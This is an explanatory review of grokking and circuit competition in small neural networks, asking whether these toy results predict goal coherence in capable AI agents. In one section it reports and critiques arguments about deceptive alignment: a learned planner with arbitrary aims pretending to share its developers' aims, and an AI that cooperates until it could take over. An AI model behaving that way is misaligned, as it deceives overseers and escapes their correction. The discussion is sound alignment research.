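# Whether toy circuit competition tells us anything about goal coherence in capable agents

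## The argument from toy networks to the goals of capable agents

Circuit competition is a process in neural network training in which one internal mechanism gains influence over the network's output at the expense of another that fits the same data. Researchers know it best from small networks trained on toy tasks, which are artificial problems with a known right answer, such as addition on a clock face. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have used these experiments to predict whether a capable AI agent will end up with one unified set of goals or several conflicting drives. The answer affects which failures to guard against, because an agent with a single wrong goal might pursue it consistently through many situations, while an agent with conflicting drives might behave well in one setting and badly in the next.

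### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on the training examples. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step, a program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it.

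A network that has to pick one answer from a list gives each candidate a score, called a logit. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If two candidates have logits of 2 and 0, they get probabilities of about 88% and 12%; double the logits to 4 and 0, and the split becomes 98% to 2%. The loss falls as the probability of the right answer rises, so a network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits, and larger weights give larger logits. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes the other way. With both forces in play, training minimises

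total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

A circuit is a part of the network's computation that does an identifiable job. Two circuits can share weights, so a circuit need not occupy its own region of the network.

Most of the later argument builds on an experiment that Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks, with about 400,000 weights, on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock (modulo 97, 90 + 10 = 3). In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect there only near step 1,000,000. They named this late shift from memorising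 to generalising "grokking". They left weight decay out of that run to show how late the shift can come. When they compared training methods on another task, adding weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, relative to most of the alternatives.

The delay depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up training. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it does.

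In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) studied what happens during the delay by taking apart a network that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represented each number by sine and cosine waves and combined the waves so that the result depended only on the sum. Because the waves repeat, this also handled the wrap-around in modular addition. The circuit grew smoothly, starting well before scores on unseen sums improved. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, then described grokking as a contest between a memorising circuit, which the network learns quickly, and a generalising circuit, which it learns slowly but which yields larger logits for the same size of weights. The word "contest" is figurative here, since neither circuit strives for anything and one comes to contribute more to the output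 only because gradient descent changes the weights.

Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, through a far longer process. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, developers make it into an assistant or an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards some outcome. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the updates make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

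### Four premises

To get from the modular-arithmetic networks to the goals of such an agent, an argument needs four premises.

1. In toy networks, rival circuits that fit the same data form, and training strengthens one at the expense of another.
2. The same process takes place when developers train frontier models.
3. Mechanisms that compete in this way carry an agent's goals.
4. The outcome of the competition fixes how coherent the agent's goals are.

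A goal here is an outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances, by whatever means are available. A drive, which is weaker, is an internal influence that pushes behaviour towards one kind of outcome, perhaps only in some contexts. Goal coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one stable set of goals across options, contexts and time.

Any of the later premises can fail while the earlier ones hold. A frontier model might contain competing circuits for spelling or arithmetic while its goals depend on something spread across the whole network, or on the instructions it is given. It might also act incoherently without any conflict of goals, because its attempts at the same task vary, as the "hot mess" theory of AI failure proposes. If a premise fails, the toy experiments no longer give a reason to expect unified goals in capable agents, though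 such agents could still have them.

### One winner or many survivors

The four premises leave open how the competition ends, and the same experiments have fed opposite conclusions.

On one reading, the general circuit wins. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) gives the plainest version of this view for goals. Ngo suggests that an agent may come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, which he calls "grokking values". An AI that began with curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world in general. His human example is the utilitarian, who starts from ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. But Ngo also notes that gradient descent changes a network only a little at a time, which tends to preserve existing values, and that later training on a narrow range of tasks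 could make a broad value more specific. He calls the whole idea very speculative.

This argument may not depend much on grokking. A commenter on Ngo's post objected that people systematise their values when they do moral philosophy, which has little to do with a training algorithm, and that an agent that cares about three things has no reason to replace them with a simpler fourth. Ngo replied that separate values leave many conflicts unresolved, and that a highly capable mind would notice and fix the parts of its thinking that make no sense. He may be right, but his reply is about what an agent would do on reflection, which a network that adds numbers modulo 113 does not do.

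Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses grokking at a different point in the argument. He contrasts two pictures of training. In one, the result depends on the path a run takes; in the other, similar runs reach much the same simple solution. He cites grokking as part of the evidence for the second, because the network reaches the exact algorithm whatever it was doing beforehand. He leans slightly towards this picture, and then asks which kinds of goal would be simplest for a network to encode. For the path-dependent picture, he cites copies of the language model BERT that had the same further training but generalised quite differently, and reinforcement learning runs in which an identical set-up sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The grokking evidence is also mixed, since Nanda and Lieberum found that the choice and number of wave frequencies varied with the random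 starting point. The networks converged on a type of algorithm but not on its details. If goals behaved in the same way, the content of the goal might be one of the details that vary.

The boldest version appeared on an alignment forum, inspired by the same analysis of modular addition, and concerns mesa-optimisers: learned components that themselves search for ways to reach some objective. Suppose that developers train a reinforcement learner until it has memorised a very complicated best response to every situation, and then keep training. A circuit that detects regularities and makes plans could be much simpler than the memorised responses. At first its plans match those responses in only a few easy situations. Wherever the planner and a rule for when to use it are together simpler than the responses they replace, pressure towards simplicity leads the network to use the planner instead,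 and a better planner takes over more situations. Training has selected this planner only for matching the right behaviour in training, so its aims elsewhere are arbitrary. If it is also far more capable than what it replaced, it might have enough spare capacity to work out that it should, for now, act as if it shared its developers' aims.

The toy experiments bear on only part of this story. They show a compact general solution displacing a memorised one. The story assumes that a planner would be the compact solution in a rich environment, and its evidence for a sudden leap in capability is an analogy with human evolution. One reply to the post argued that grokking supplies no mechanism here, because its set-ups differ materially from language model training; at most it suggests that simple general solutions often exist and that complexity penalties favour them. Grokking is also less abrupt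 than it looks. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, pointed out that the published curve has a logarithmic time axis, and that accuracy on unseen examples climbs from roughly step 30,000 to step 800,000, about three quarters of the run.

Pope also argued from circuits to values, but in his own way. He reasoned that a general circuit predicts more of the training examples correctly, so gradient descent reinforces it more often, and it gradually absorbs the narrow circuits. He suggested that capable systems might come to prefer single grand explanations, as people do when they take up ideologies, and that this could help or harm depending on what the system generalised. He later decided that he had been far too excited about grokking and that it was probably an unimportant artefact of optimisation. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, had raised a related doubt in the comments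 on the original post. He noted that grokking had appeared in very simple, abstract mathematics, where memorising and the true rule may be the only two solutions. In most networks, he thought, shallow circuits combine step by step into slightly more general ones, and no general circuit takes over from the rest.

The same data also fit the opposite reading, in which the losing circuits survive. Varma and colleagues describe the network at the end of grokking as a mixture of a strong generalising circuit and a weak memorising one. They proved that, in a simplified model, the best solution may give the weaker circuit either no weight or less weight, depending on how quickly outputs grow as the parameters grow. If remnants can persist in a tiny network whose task has one right answer, an agent trained on thousands of loosely related tasks could plausibly keep many. This fits shard theory, which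 treats motivation as a collection of influences that different contexts activate. Ngo is sympathetic to that theory but responds that bargaining among such influences could leave some with almost no power.

His answer points to a gap in the survival reading: a circuit can persist with little effect on the network's answers. The memorising and generalising circuits agree on every training example and differ only on unseen ones, where the stronger circuit may determine nearly every answer. To infer conflicting drives from surviving circuits, one would have to show that the weaker mechanism still changes what the agent does, at least in unfamiliar situations.

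### What a toy result can support

In a 2024 interview, Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI alignment podcast AXRP, asked Vikrant Varma, the first author of the circuit-efficiency paper, why alignment researchers should study grokking. It happens in toy settings and, as far as Filan knew, nobody had seen it in the training runs that people care about. Varma said that in 2021 there had been two reasons. The first was that grokking looked, on the surface, like a network that behaved normally, then suddenly understood something and generalised very differently, which resembles the scenario of an AI that cooperates until it realises it could take over. The second, which was Varma's own reason, was that grokking was a confusing fact about deep learning, and a researcher who explained it might learn what kinds of program training tends to find.

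Neither reason requires goals to compete as circuits do. The resemblance prompts worry, though Varma himself called it superficial. The scientific reason is stronger but more limited, because understanding how training determines which of two ways a network adds numbers is only a start on understanding how it shapes an agent. Much of the disagreement over grokking comes from people using one experiment to support claims of different strength, so it helps to rank them.

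| Grade of support | What the claim asserts | Example from toy networks | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Something can happen | One circuit can displace another after the network already answers every training example correctly | An agent's goals could shift late in training while its scores stay flat |
| Mechanism | A particular cause may be at work and is worth looking for | Weight decay favours the circuit that gets larger logits from the same size of weights | Pressure towards simplicity merges narrow drives into one broad goal |
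| Direction | A given change pushes the outcome a known way | More training data favours the generalising circuit | More varied training makes goals more coherent |
| Size or frequency | The effect is this large, or this common | The share of runs that end in an even mixture of circuits | The share of agents that keep conflicting drives |

One clean case is enough to show that something is possible, though only in systems of the kind in the experiment. A toy result can suggest a mechanism for larger models, but researchers still have to look for it there. To predict the direction of an effect in a larger system, they also need to show that the mechanism operates there and that other influences don't outweigh it. To estimate the effect's size or frequency, they need measurements of that system.

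By this standard, the forum argument about planners offers a possibility and a sketch of a mechanism. Ngo predicts that values will tend to become simpler and broader, but grokking provides only a candidate mechanism for that change. Varma and colleagues draw more limited conclusions from their own results. They expect the notions of circuit, efficiency and speed of learning to apply in realistic training, but they add that realistic models have many families of circuits, and that the sharp transition in their experiments depended on there being nothing between the memorising and generalising clusters.

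Their theory predicts that a network that has grokked modular addition will return to memorising if it is trained further on too little data, that the change will be sharp, and that the threshold amount of data will not depend on the strength of weight decay. Experiments confirmed all three predictions. But even for modular addition, the theory does not predict where the threshold lies, as Varma agreed when Filan asked. An estimate of how often capable agents will have divided goals would therefore have to come from studying the agents themselves.

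## How circuits compete in small networks

Varma and colleagues attribute grokking to the penalty on large weights. Their theory describes how one circuit displaces another precisely enough to support calculations, and it allows the competition to end in more than one way.

### Efficiency and the three ingredients

A memorising circuit, which works like a lookup table, and a generalising circuit can both fit every training example, but weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights to produce the same output. If the generalising circuit needs weights with a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 1 to give the right answer a certain logit, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 2, then the memorising circuit's penalty is four times as large, because weight decay penalises the squared norm. Gradient descent can then keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the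 generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, without changing any training answers.

The efficiency of a circuit is how strong an output it produces for a given size of its weights. A difference in efficiency explains why the generalising circuit ends up stronger, but not why this happens so late. To get the delay as well, the theory needs three ingredients:

1. The network can form both a memorising and a generalising circuit, and both fit the training data.
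2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

To check that these are enough, the researchers built a simulation without a neural network. They wrote two fixed lookup tables, a generalising one that gave correct answers on unseen examples and a memorising one that gave confident wrong answers, and let gradient descent adjust only how strongly each contributed to the output. Each table's strength was the product of two numbers. The gradient on either number is proportional to the other, so a table that starts with one tiny number grows slowly at first. With a norm of 1 for the generalising table and 2 for the memorising one, the generalising table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then replaced the memorising one, and the loss on unseen examples fell late, as in grokking. When the researchers raised the generalising table's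 norm to 4, that table never grew. When they made both tables learn at the same speed, the loss on unseen examples fell along with the training loss.

The simulation assumes that networks learn to memorise faster than they learn to generalise, but it does not explain why. Varma gave Filan a tentative explanation, crediting earlier work on learning with several components. A network can memorise one answer at a time, and each stored answer lowers the loss by itself, whereas a generalising algorithm needs several parts, none of which helps much until the others work. This leaves unclear why gradient descent would start building the parts at all. The most plausible answer Varma had heard was that a randomly initialised network already contains faint versions of the useful circuits, which give training a weak push in their direction.

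### Why memorising gets costlier with more data

The second ingredient can be explained by adding one example to the training data of a network that already fits that data as efficiently as possible. If the network predicts the new example correctly, the same weights still work and its efficiency stays the same. If it gets the example wrong, training has to change the weights. The changed network will usually be less efficient, and it cannot be more efficient, because the old one was already the most efficient fit to the earlier examples.

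A generalising circuit gets each new example right, so its efficiency should not depend on the size of the dataset. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and has to store each one, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. With only four or five examples, a lookup table is probably more efficient than a circuit for modular addition. At some larger dataset size the two are equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size.

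Training should favour the generalising circuit when the dataset is larger than the critical size, and the memorising circuit when it is smaller. The strength of weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits, so it should affect how fast the network changes but not the critical size. If a task has few possible inputs, even the complete dataset might be smaller than the critical size, in which case training would not favour the generalising circuit.

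### Testing the theory on modular addition

The researchers tested these ideas on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and its attention layers let each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. The full addition table has 12,769 entries.

They first measured each circuit's efficiency directly, using networks that had only that circuit. To get networks that only memorised, they gave the training examples random labels, which left no rule to find. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the output matched the wave patterns of the known addition algorithm. The weights needed to produce a logit of a given size grew with the dataset in the memorising networks but stayed the same size in the generalising ones.

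This is the most direct evidence for the theory, though the measurements varied a good deal with the random starting point, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Random labels may also make memorising look less efficient than it is for real sums. In real addition, 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 have the same answer, so a network can store one answer for both, which it can't do with random labels.

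The researchers call a network's return to memorising "ungrokking". To produce it, they trained networks on the full table until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training them on only a small part of it. In one set of runs, this part ranged from 390 to 1,494 sums. The networks still answered all of those sums correctly, but when the set was small enough, their accuracy on the rest of the table fell, often to nearly zero. Changing the strength of weight decay barely affected how final accuracy varied with dataset size. The researchers also found ungrokking on nine other tasks, and in most of them the dataset size below which it occurred did not depend on weight decay.

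Ungrokking counts against some rival explanations of grokking. If a network grokked only because it had found a good way to represent numbers, or had reached the right solution by a random walk, removing training examples would not make it lose that solution. Ungrokking also differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning from new data, because ungrokking involves no new data. The network therefore keeps relying on the winning circuit only while the training data favour it.

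The critical dataset size is less definite than the theory suggests. Some networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached 70% accuracy on unseen sums, while networks that had first learned the whole table ended up at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 sums. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because initialisation and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) measures how much of the task the training data must cover in networks with about 12,000 weights, and treats the critical dataset size as the circuit-level counterpart of this threshold.

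Near the critical dataset size, the theory also allows semi-grokking, in which a network improves late in training but stops at middling accuracy because neither circuit dominates. The researchers looked for it in 200 runs, using ten random starts at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 runs clearly ended in this state, and the example they show reached 83% accuracy.

Those six runs are weak evidence for a lasting mixture. The researchers chose the dataset sizes to make a near tie likely, so we can infer little from the 3% figure about how common mixtures are in general. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data and then generalised fully. One run with 1,532 sums held at about 55% for ten million passes before it jumped to 100%. The researchers guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with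 more time.

Ungrokking gives better evidence, because networks that start from the generalising solution settle much sooner. At intermediate dataset sizes, some of them settled at middling accuracy. Across these runs, the strength of the generalising circuit relative to the memorising one rose steadily with the amount of data, over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy can therefore change sharply while the balance between circuits changes gradually, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest logit.

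### A worked example: one winner or a mixture

To see when the weaker circuit survives, suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^k. This is exactly true in a plain network with k layers and no constant terms, because each layer contributes one factor of c. A circuit with norm P at output strength 1 then needs a norm of w^(1/k) × P to reach strength w.

Let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits. If both give the same logits on the training examples, the prediction loss depends only on the total, w_G + w_M. Fix that total at 1. The only thing left to minimise is the weight penalty, which is proportional to

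w_G^(2/k) × P_G² + w_M^(2/k) × P_M².

Take P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, so that the memorising circuit is the less efficient one.

With k = 1, the penalty is w_G² + 4w_M². Strengthening the generalising circuit slightly raises the penalty by 2w_G per unit, and strengthening the memorising circuit raises it by 8w_M. The minimum lies where these rates are equal, at w_G = 0.8 and w_M = 0.2. The penalty there is 0.8, compared with 1 for the generalising circuit alone. The memorising circuit keeps 20% of the output because a small contribution from it adds very little to the penalty, while the last part of the generalising circuit's contribution adds relatively more.

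With k = 2, the penalty is w_G + 4w_M. Moving output from the memorising circuit to the generalising one cuts that output's contribution to the penalty to a quarter, however large either circuit is, so the memorising circuit ends up producing no output. With a larger k, each extra unit of output adds less to the penalty as a circuit grows, which favours concentrating all the output in one circuit even more strongly. At k = 4, for instance, the penalty would be about 2.7 for the 80/20 split, against 1 for the generalising circuit alone.

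Varma and colleagues prove the general result for any number of circuits in Theorem D.4 of their appendix. With ordinary weight decay and k below 2, each circuit's share is proportional to P^(−2k/(2−k)). At k = 1 the exponent is −2, so a circuit with twice the norm gets a quarter of its rival's strength, or 20% of the total, as in the example. If k is 2 or more, every circuit except the most efficient gets zero. The table shows the results of the formula for two gaps in efficiency.

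| k | Memorising circuit's share if P_M = 2 | Its share if P_M = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.2 | 11% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 36% |
| 2 or more | 0% | 0% |

The theory allows either a single winner or a lasting mixture but does not predict which a given network will reach, and the researchers left that to experiment. A one-layer transformer passes its input through several weight matrices, which would suggest a k above 2 and a single winner. The observed mixtures suggest that counting layers is too crude, or that some other assumption of the theorem fails. The theorem also describes only the lowest-loss arrangement of fixed circuits, which gradient descent may not reach.

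Even the 20% that remains at k = 1 need not change any answers. Suppose the two circuits share a total logit of 10. On an unseen sum, the generalising circuit gives 8 to the right answer and the memorising circuit gives 2 to a wrong one. With 113 possible answers, the network still gives the right one a probability of about 96%, compared with 99.5% if the generalising circuit supplied all 10. In this simplified model, accuracy would jump from 0% to 100% as soon as the generalising circuit became the stronger one. Varma explained to Filan that real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the generalising circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others. So in a semi-grokked network, one circuit determines the answers to some sums and the other determines the rest.

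### Sparse and dense subnetworks

As in modular addition, one mechanism displaces another in sparse parity, a toy task used in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023). Each input is a row of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three. A network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons grokked the task when trained on 1,000 examples.

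They then removed neurons one at a time, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, to find the smallest subnetwork that still gave the same predictions as the whole network. Before the transition, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, they depended on only 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. Until shortly before the transition, these neurons had weights of about the same average size as the others. Then their weights grew rapidly while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. The rest of the network also became worse at predicting by itself.

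Merrill and colleagues could identify the winning neurons, which makes the competition more concrete here than in modular addition. The result also fits the efficiency theory fairly well. Their loss function stops rewarding larger outputs once an answer is right by a fixed margin, so weight decay becomes the main pressure after the network has fitted the training data, which is when the small subnetwork took over.

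However, none of the runs reached the smallest possible solution, which computes this parity with 4 neurons. The sizes 6 and 8 match two other constructions, so the researchers suggested that their networks used something similar. A preference for efficient circuits therefore does not guarantee that a network will find the smallest one.

Merrill and colleagues also doubted that the losing side was purely a memoriser. In a separate experiment on modular arithmetic, a network learning division got almost no unseen examples right before it grokked, but one learning addition did better than chance. Its accuracy matched the share of unseen sums that it could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result. It had already made a small generalisation, that order does not matter in addition. So even in a toy task, the memorising and generalising sides are not cleanly separated.

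### When something other than efficiency decides

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it, as in the best-known run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has a built-in bias that also favours efficient circuits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which studies addition modulo 31, proposes using the learning rule to select among solutions. It also reports that how the optimiser applies weight decay matters.

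Two studies of in-context learning show in more detail how other factors can determine the outcome of circuit competition. In in-context learning, a network uses examples in its input to do a task, with no change to its weights.

#### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained two labelled pictures and then an unlabelled one from the same class as one of the first two. The 12,800 classes kept the same labels throughout training. The network could copy the label of the matching picture in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or it could store each class's label in its weights and use the sequence only to narrow the choice to two labels.

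The researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence to tell these strategies apart. A network that copies gives the swapped label, while one that relies on stored labels gives the original. Copying dominated early in training. The two strategies then coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the stored-label strategy eventually took over.

The researchers located the change by swapping layers between saved versions of the same network. Giving earlier versions the second layer from the end of training barely changed their behaviour, except in versions from the very start of learning. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped behaviour from changing any further. Both strategies therefore use much the same second layer and compete over the first. As the network stops copying, attention in the first layer shifts from the previous item in the sequence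 to the current one.

Sharing a layer also lets one strategy help the other to form. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that only copying would work. Learning stalled for a long time, but it was quick when they took the second layer from a network that had already ended up with the stored-label strategy. That layer might have carried traces of an earlier copying phase, so they repeated the test with second layers from networks trained on data where copying was never useful. Layers saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still let copying develop, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the stored-label strategy had fully formed, copying no longer appeared even on data that allowed both. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

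Their mathematical model of the process has no penalty on the size of the weights. It has roughly this form:

loss = (copying error + μ) × (stored-label error) + α × (penalty for having both first-layer parts).

The two errors share two components, which represent the second layer, and each also has one of its own. The component for stored labels is eight times as large as the one for copying, so it takes longer to learn. When the constant μ is positive, copying is at a disadvantage in the long run because even perfect copying leaves the loss above zero. In simulations, copying appeared first and then faded, as it did in the real network, but it lasted when μ was set to zero.

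Copying is harder than using stored labels partly because the matching picture in the sequence is usually a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers used the identical drawing instead, copying persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network over the length of the run. The final winner here depended on how well each strategy could do on the data, and a modest change to the data reversed the result.

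#### Competition by speed

In modular addition, the circuit that forms more slowly can prevail because it is more efficient. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, describe a case where the first circuit to form can prevent the other from forming. Their two-layer transformers predicted the next state in sequences from Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, and counted as one training task.

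A network can memorise the tables of all the training chains, work out which chain produced a sequence and look up the probabilities. It can also form a circuit called an induction head, which counts which states tend to follow the current one within the sequence itself and so works for chains the network has never seen. The outcome switched sharply near 94 training chains. Networks trained on fewer chains went on to memorise, while those trained on more formed the induction head. In 64 runs with exactly 94 chains, the networks formed it either early or not at all within 50,000 training steps.

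Gibson and colleagues explain the switch with a simple model, in which the network blends the predictions of two circuits:

prediction = g × (circuit A's prediction) + (1 − g) × (circuit B's prediction).

If circuit A gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit B does, training increases g. Updates to A's weights are proportional to g and updates to B's to 1 − g, so at g = 0.9, A's updates are nine times as large as B's, other things being equal. A small early lead can therefore grow until the trailing circuit almost stops learning, even if that circuit would have been better in the end. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains, so the induction head forms first only when there are more than 94 chains.

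The researchers tested this explanation with two interventions. In one, they cut the updates to a key part of the induction head to a tenth of their normal size, without changing what the network could compute. This roughly doubled the threshold. In the other, they made memorising faster by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Both interventions give memorising more of a head start, so a race would raise the threshold in each case. Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test, because the other intervention also gives the network information it would otherwise have to work out.

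The circuit that forms first does not always last. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, networks formed the induction head first but later switched to memorising, which gives lower loss on the training chains because a memorised table gives good predictions after fewer observations. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorises first and generalises later. The switch took longer as the number of chains approached 7,000. Above that number, the researchers expect that memorising would never take over, because the network cannot store and retrieve so many tables. They extrapolated this limit from how the delay grew, and another of their estimates puts it nearer 5,000. Speed therefore determines which circuit forms first, but which one remains depends on the loss each can reach and the network's capacity.

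A sharp threshold in the amount of data does not by itself show which kind of competition is occurring. Modular addition and the Markov chains both have one, but only the threshold for the chains has been shown to move when researchers change how fast a circuit learns. In ungrokking, the generalising circuit is already fully formed when training switches to the smaller dataset, yet the memorising circuit still displaces it, so learning speed cannot explain the result. The two tasks also differ in how well the competing circuits fit the training data. Both circuits for modular addition can answer every training example perfectly, whereas with a moderate number of Markov chains, memorising predicts the training data better than generalising does.

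Gibson and colleagues also offer an explanation, for this one task, of why training starts to build a circuit before its parts are useful. They calculated that small statistical regularities in the sequences push the first updates towards the induction head. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. In a simplified network, they removed this regularity by resampling one state in each sequence. As they had predicted, the attention to the previous state that the circuit needs then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

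### How literal the two circuits are

The calculation with w_G and w_M assumes that the two circuits have separate weights and that the network adds their outputs. Varma told Filan that this is "completely unrealistic", though it makes good predictions. In real networks, the weights of the memorising and generalising circuits overlap far more than they would by chance. He thought this was probably because some weights start out large and both circuits use them. When Filan asked whether the circuits simply grow and shrink or cannibalise each other, Varma said that cannibalising might be closer to the truth if they compete for many of the same weights. He also expected one memorising circuit to change gradually into another during training, whereas in the theory the circuit is fixed and only becomes weaker.

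The circuits are hard to measure separately because both raise the logit of the right answer on training examples. Varma and colleagues know what the addition algorithm's output looks like, so they can estimate how much of a network's output comes from it. They do not know how the network memorises, so they count everything left over as memorisation. The estimate for the addition algorithm can include some of the memorising circuit's contribution, so this method tends to overstate generalisation and understate memorisation. They found that the balance shifts steadily with dataset size, and the direction of that shift is easier to trust than the exact ratios.

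People also disagree about how many algorithms a network develops during training. A forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, argues against the idea that a network first memorises and later stumbles on the general solution. Nanda and Lieberum's analysis of modular addition showed the general circuit growing from early in training, so the post describes both algorithms as developing together in the same weights, with only one visible in the network's answers. One commenter replied that, on a strict definition, the network has a new algorithm each time it gains or loses a piece of circuitry, so it passes through dozens rather than two. Another pictured many subnetworks that training adjusts at once. These descriptions fit the same measurements and differ mainly in how similar two computations must be to count as one.

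Whether a circuit memorises or generalises may depend on its training data. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network containing only the parts that their transformers used to recognise and look up training chains. The network memorised when it was trained on few chains. With a very large number of chains and enough room in its internal summary of the sequence, the same design predicted unseen chains as well as the best general method, even though it had no induction head.

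The competitors are more separate in some toy tasks than in others. In sparse parity, the winner is a handful of neurons that researchers can isolate. In the character-labelling task, half of the losing circuit remains in use as part of the winner. In modular addition, the two competitors differ clearly in the answers they produce but not in the weights they occupy. The strongest evidence from these experiments is for competition between ways of computing an answer, which can occur without two separate parts in the network.

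## Where frontier training departs from toy training

The efficiency theory describes a network that trains repeatedly on a few thousand sums until it answers all of them correctly. Frontier training differs at almost every stage, so whether the same process can occur there depends on which toy conditions each step of the theory requires.

| | Toy network | Frontier model | What the theory needs |
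|---|---|---|---|
| Data | At most 12,769 sums, repeated thousands of times or more | Trillions of varied tokens, most of them seen about once | Two circuits that both fit all the training data |
| Regularisation | Weight decay, often strong | Weight decay, usually mild where the settings are public | A penalty that decides between those circuits |
| Scale | One task | Many skills in one network | Two clusters of circuits with nothing between them |
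| Objective | One right answer per input | Text prediction, then reward for sequences of actions | A fixed set of examples |
| Starting point | Random weights | A model that has already learned from text | A generalising circuit that takes longer to learn |

### Data that the model sees about once

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) says that models that must run on little compute are currently trained on about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. At that ratio, a model with 8 billion weights would be trained on 16 trillion tokens.

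Repetition makes memorising useful. If training returns to the same sum a thousand times, a stored answer lowers the loss each time. Storing a passage that appears only once doesn't help later unless something similar turns up. So training never selects between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that both fit the whole corpus perfectly.

That perfect fit matters because, from then on, only weight decay moves the weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has two weights, which start at −1 and 1, and a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example. Gradient descent soon brings the weights to about 0 and 2, which would give 8 as the answer to 3 + 4. Weight decay then slowly brings them close to 1 and 1, the smallest pair that fits, and the model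 can add other numbers too.

Unlike the toy models, language models still have a substantial prediction loss at the end of pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained billion-weight models on 140 tokens per weight. The best finished with a loss of 2.61 on unseen text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the correct next token. Larger models do better, but text is only partly predictable, so prediction errors continue to change the weights throughout pretraining.

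A critical dataset size might still apply to individual skills. The numbers from 0 to 99 give only 10,000 possible addition problems, and a web corpus probably repeats many of them often enough for memorizing the answers to be useful. Pairs of ten-digit numbers give about 10^20 problems, so almost none recurs and only a general method helps. For each skill, the number of distinct examples in the training data and how often they recur would matter much more than the total amount of text.

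The evidence for such thresholds is indirect. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a dataset size below which language models do not generalise, but its set-up was designed to produce grokking. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite a finding that smooth overall loss curves can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which become visible when researchers separate the loss by type of example. These gains could reflect thresholds for individual skills, but a skill might also improve suddenly because it needs several parts to work together, without competition from a memorising circuit.

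Even a clear threshold would be weak evidence for circuit competition, because it has another possible explanation. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022) studied a toy model that learns ordinary addition by arranging its representations of the numbers evenly along a line. Each pair of training sums with the same answer adds one constraint on the arrangement. With less than about 40% of the possible sums, these constraints usually don't determine the arrangement. On this account, the threshold is the smallest amount of data that can determine the general method, and it can occur without a competing circuit or a penalty on weights.

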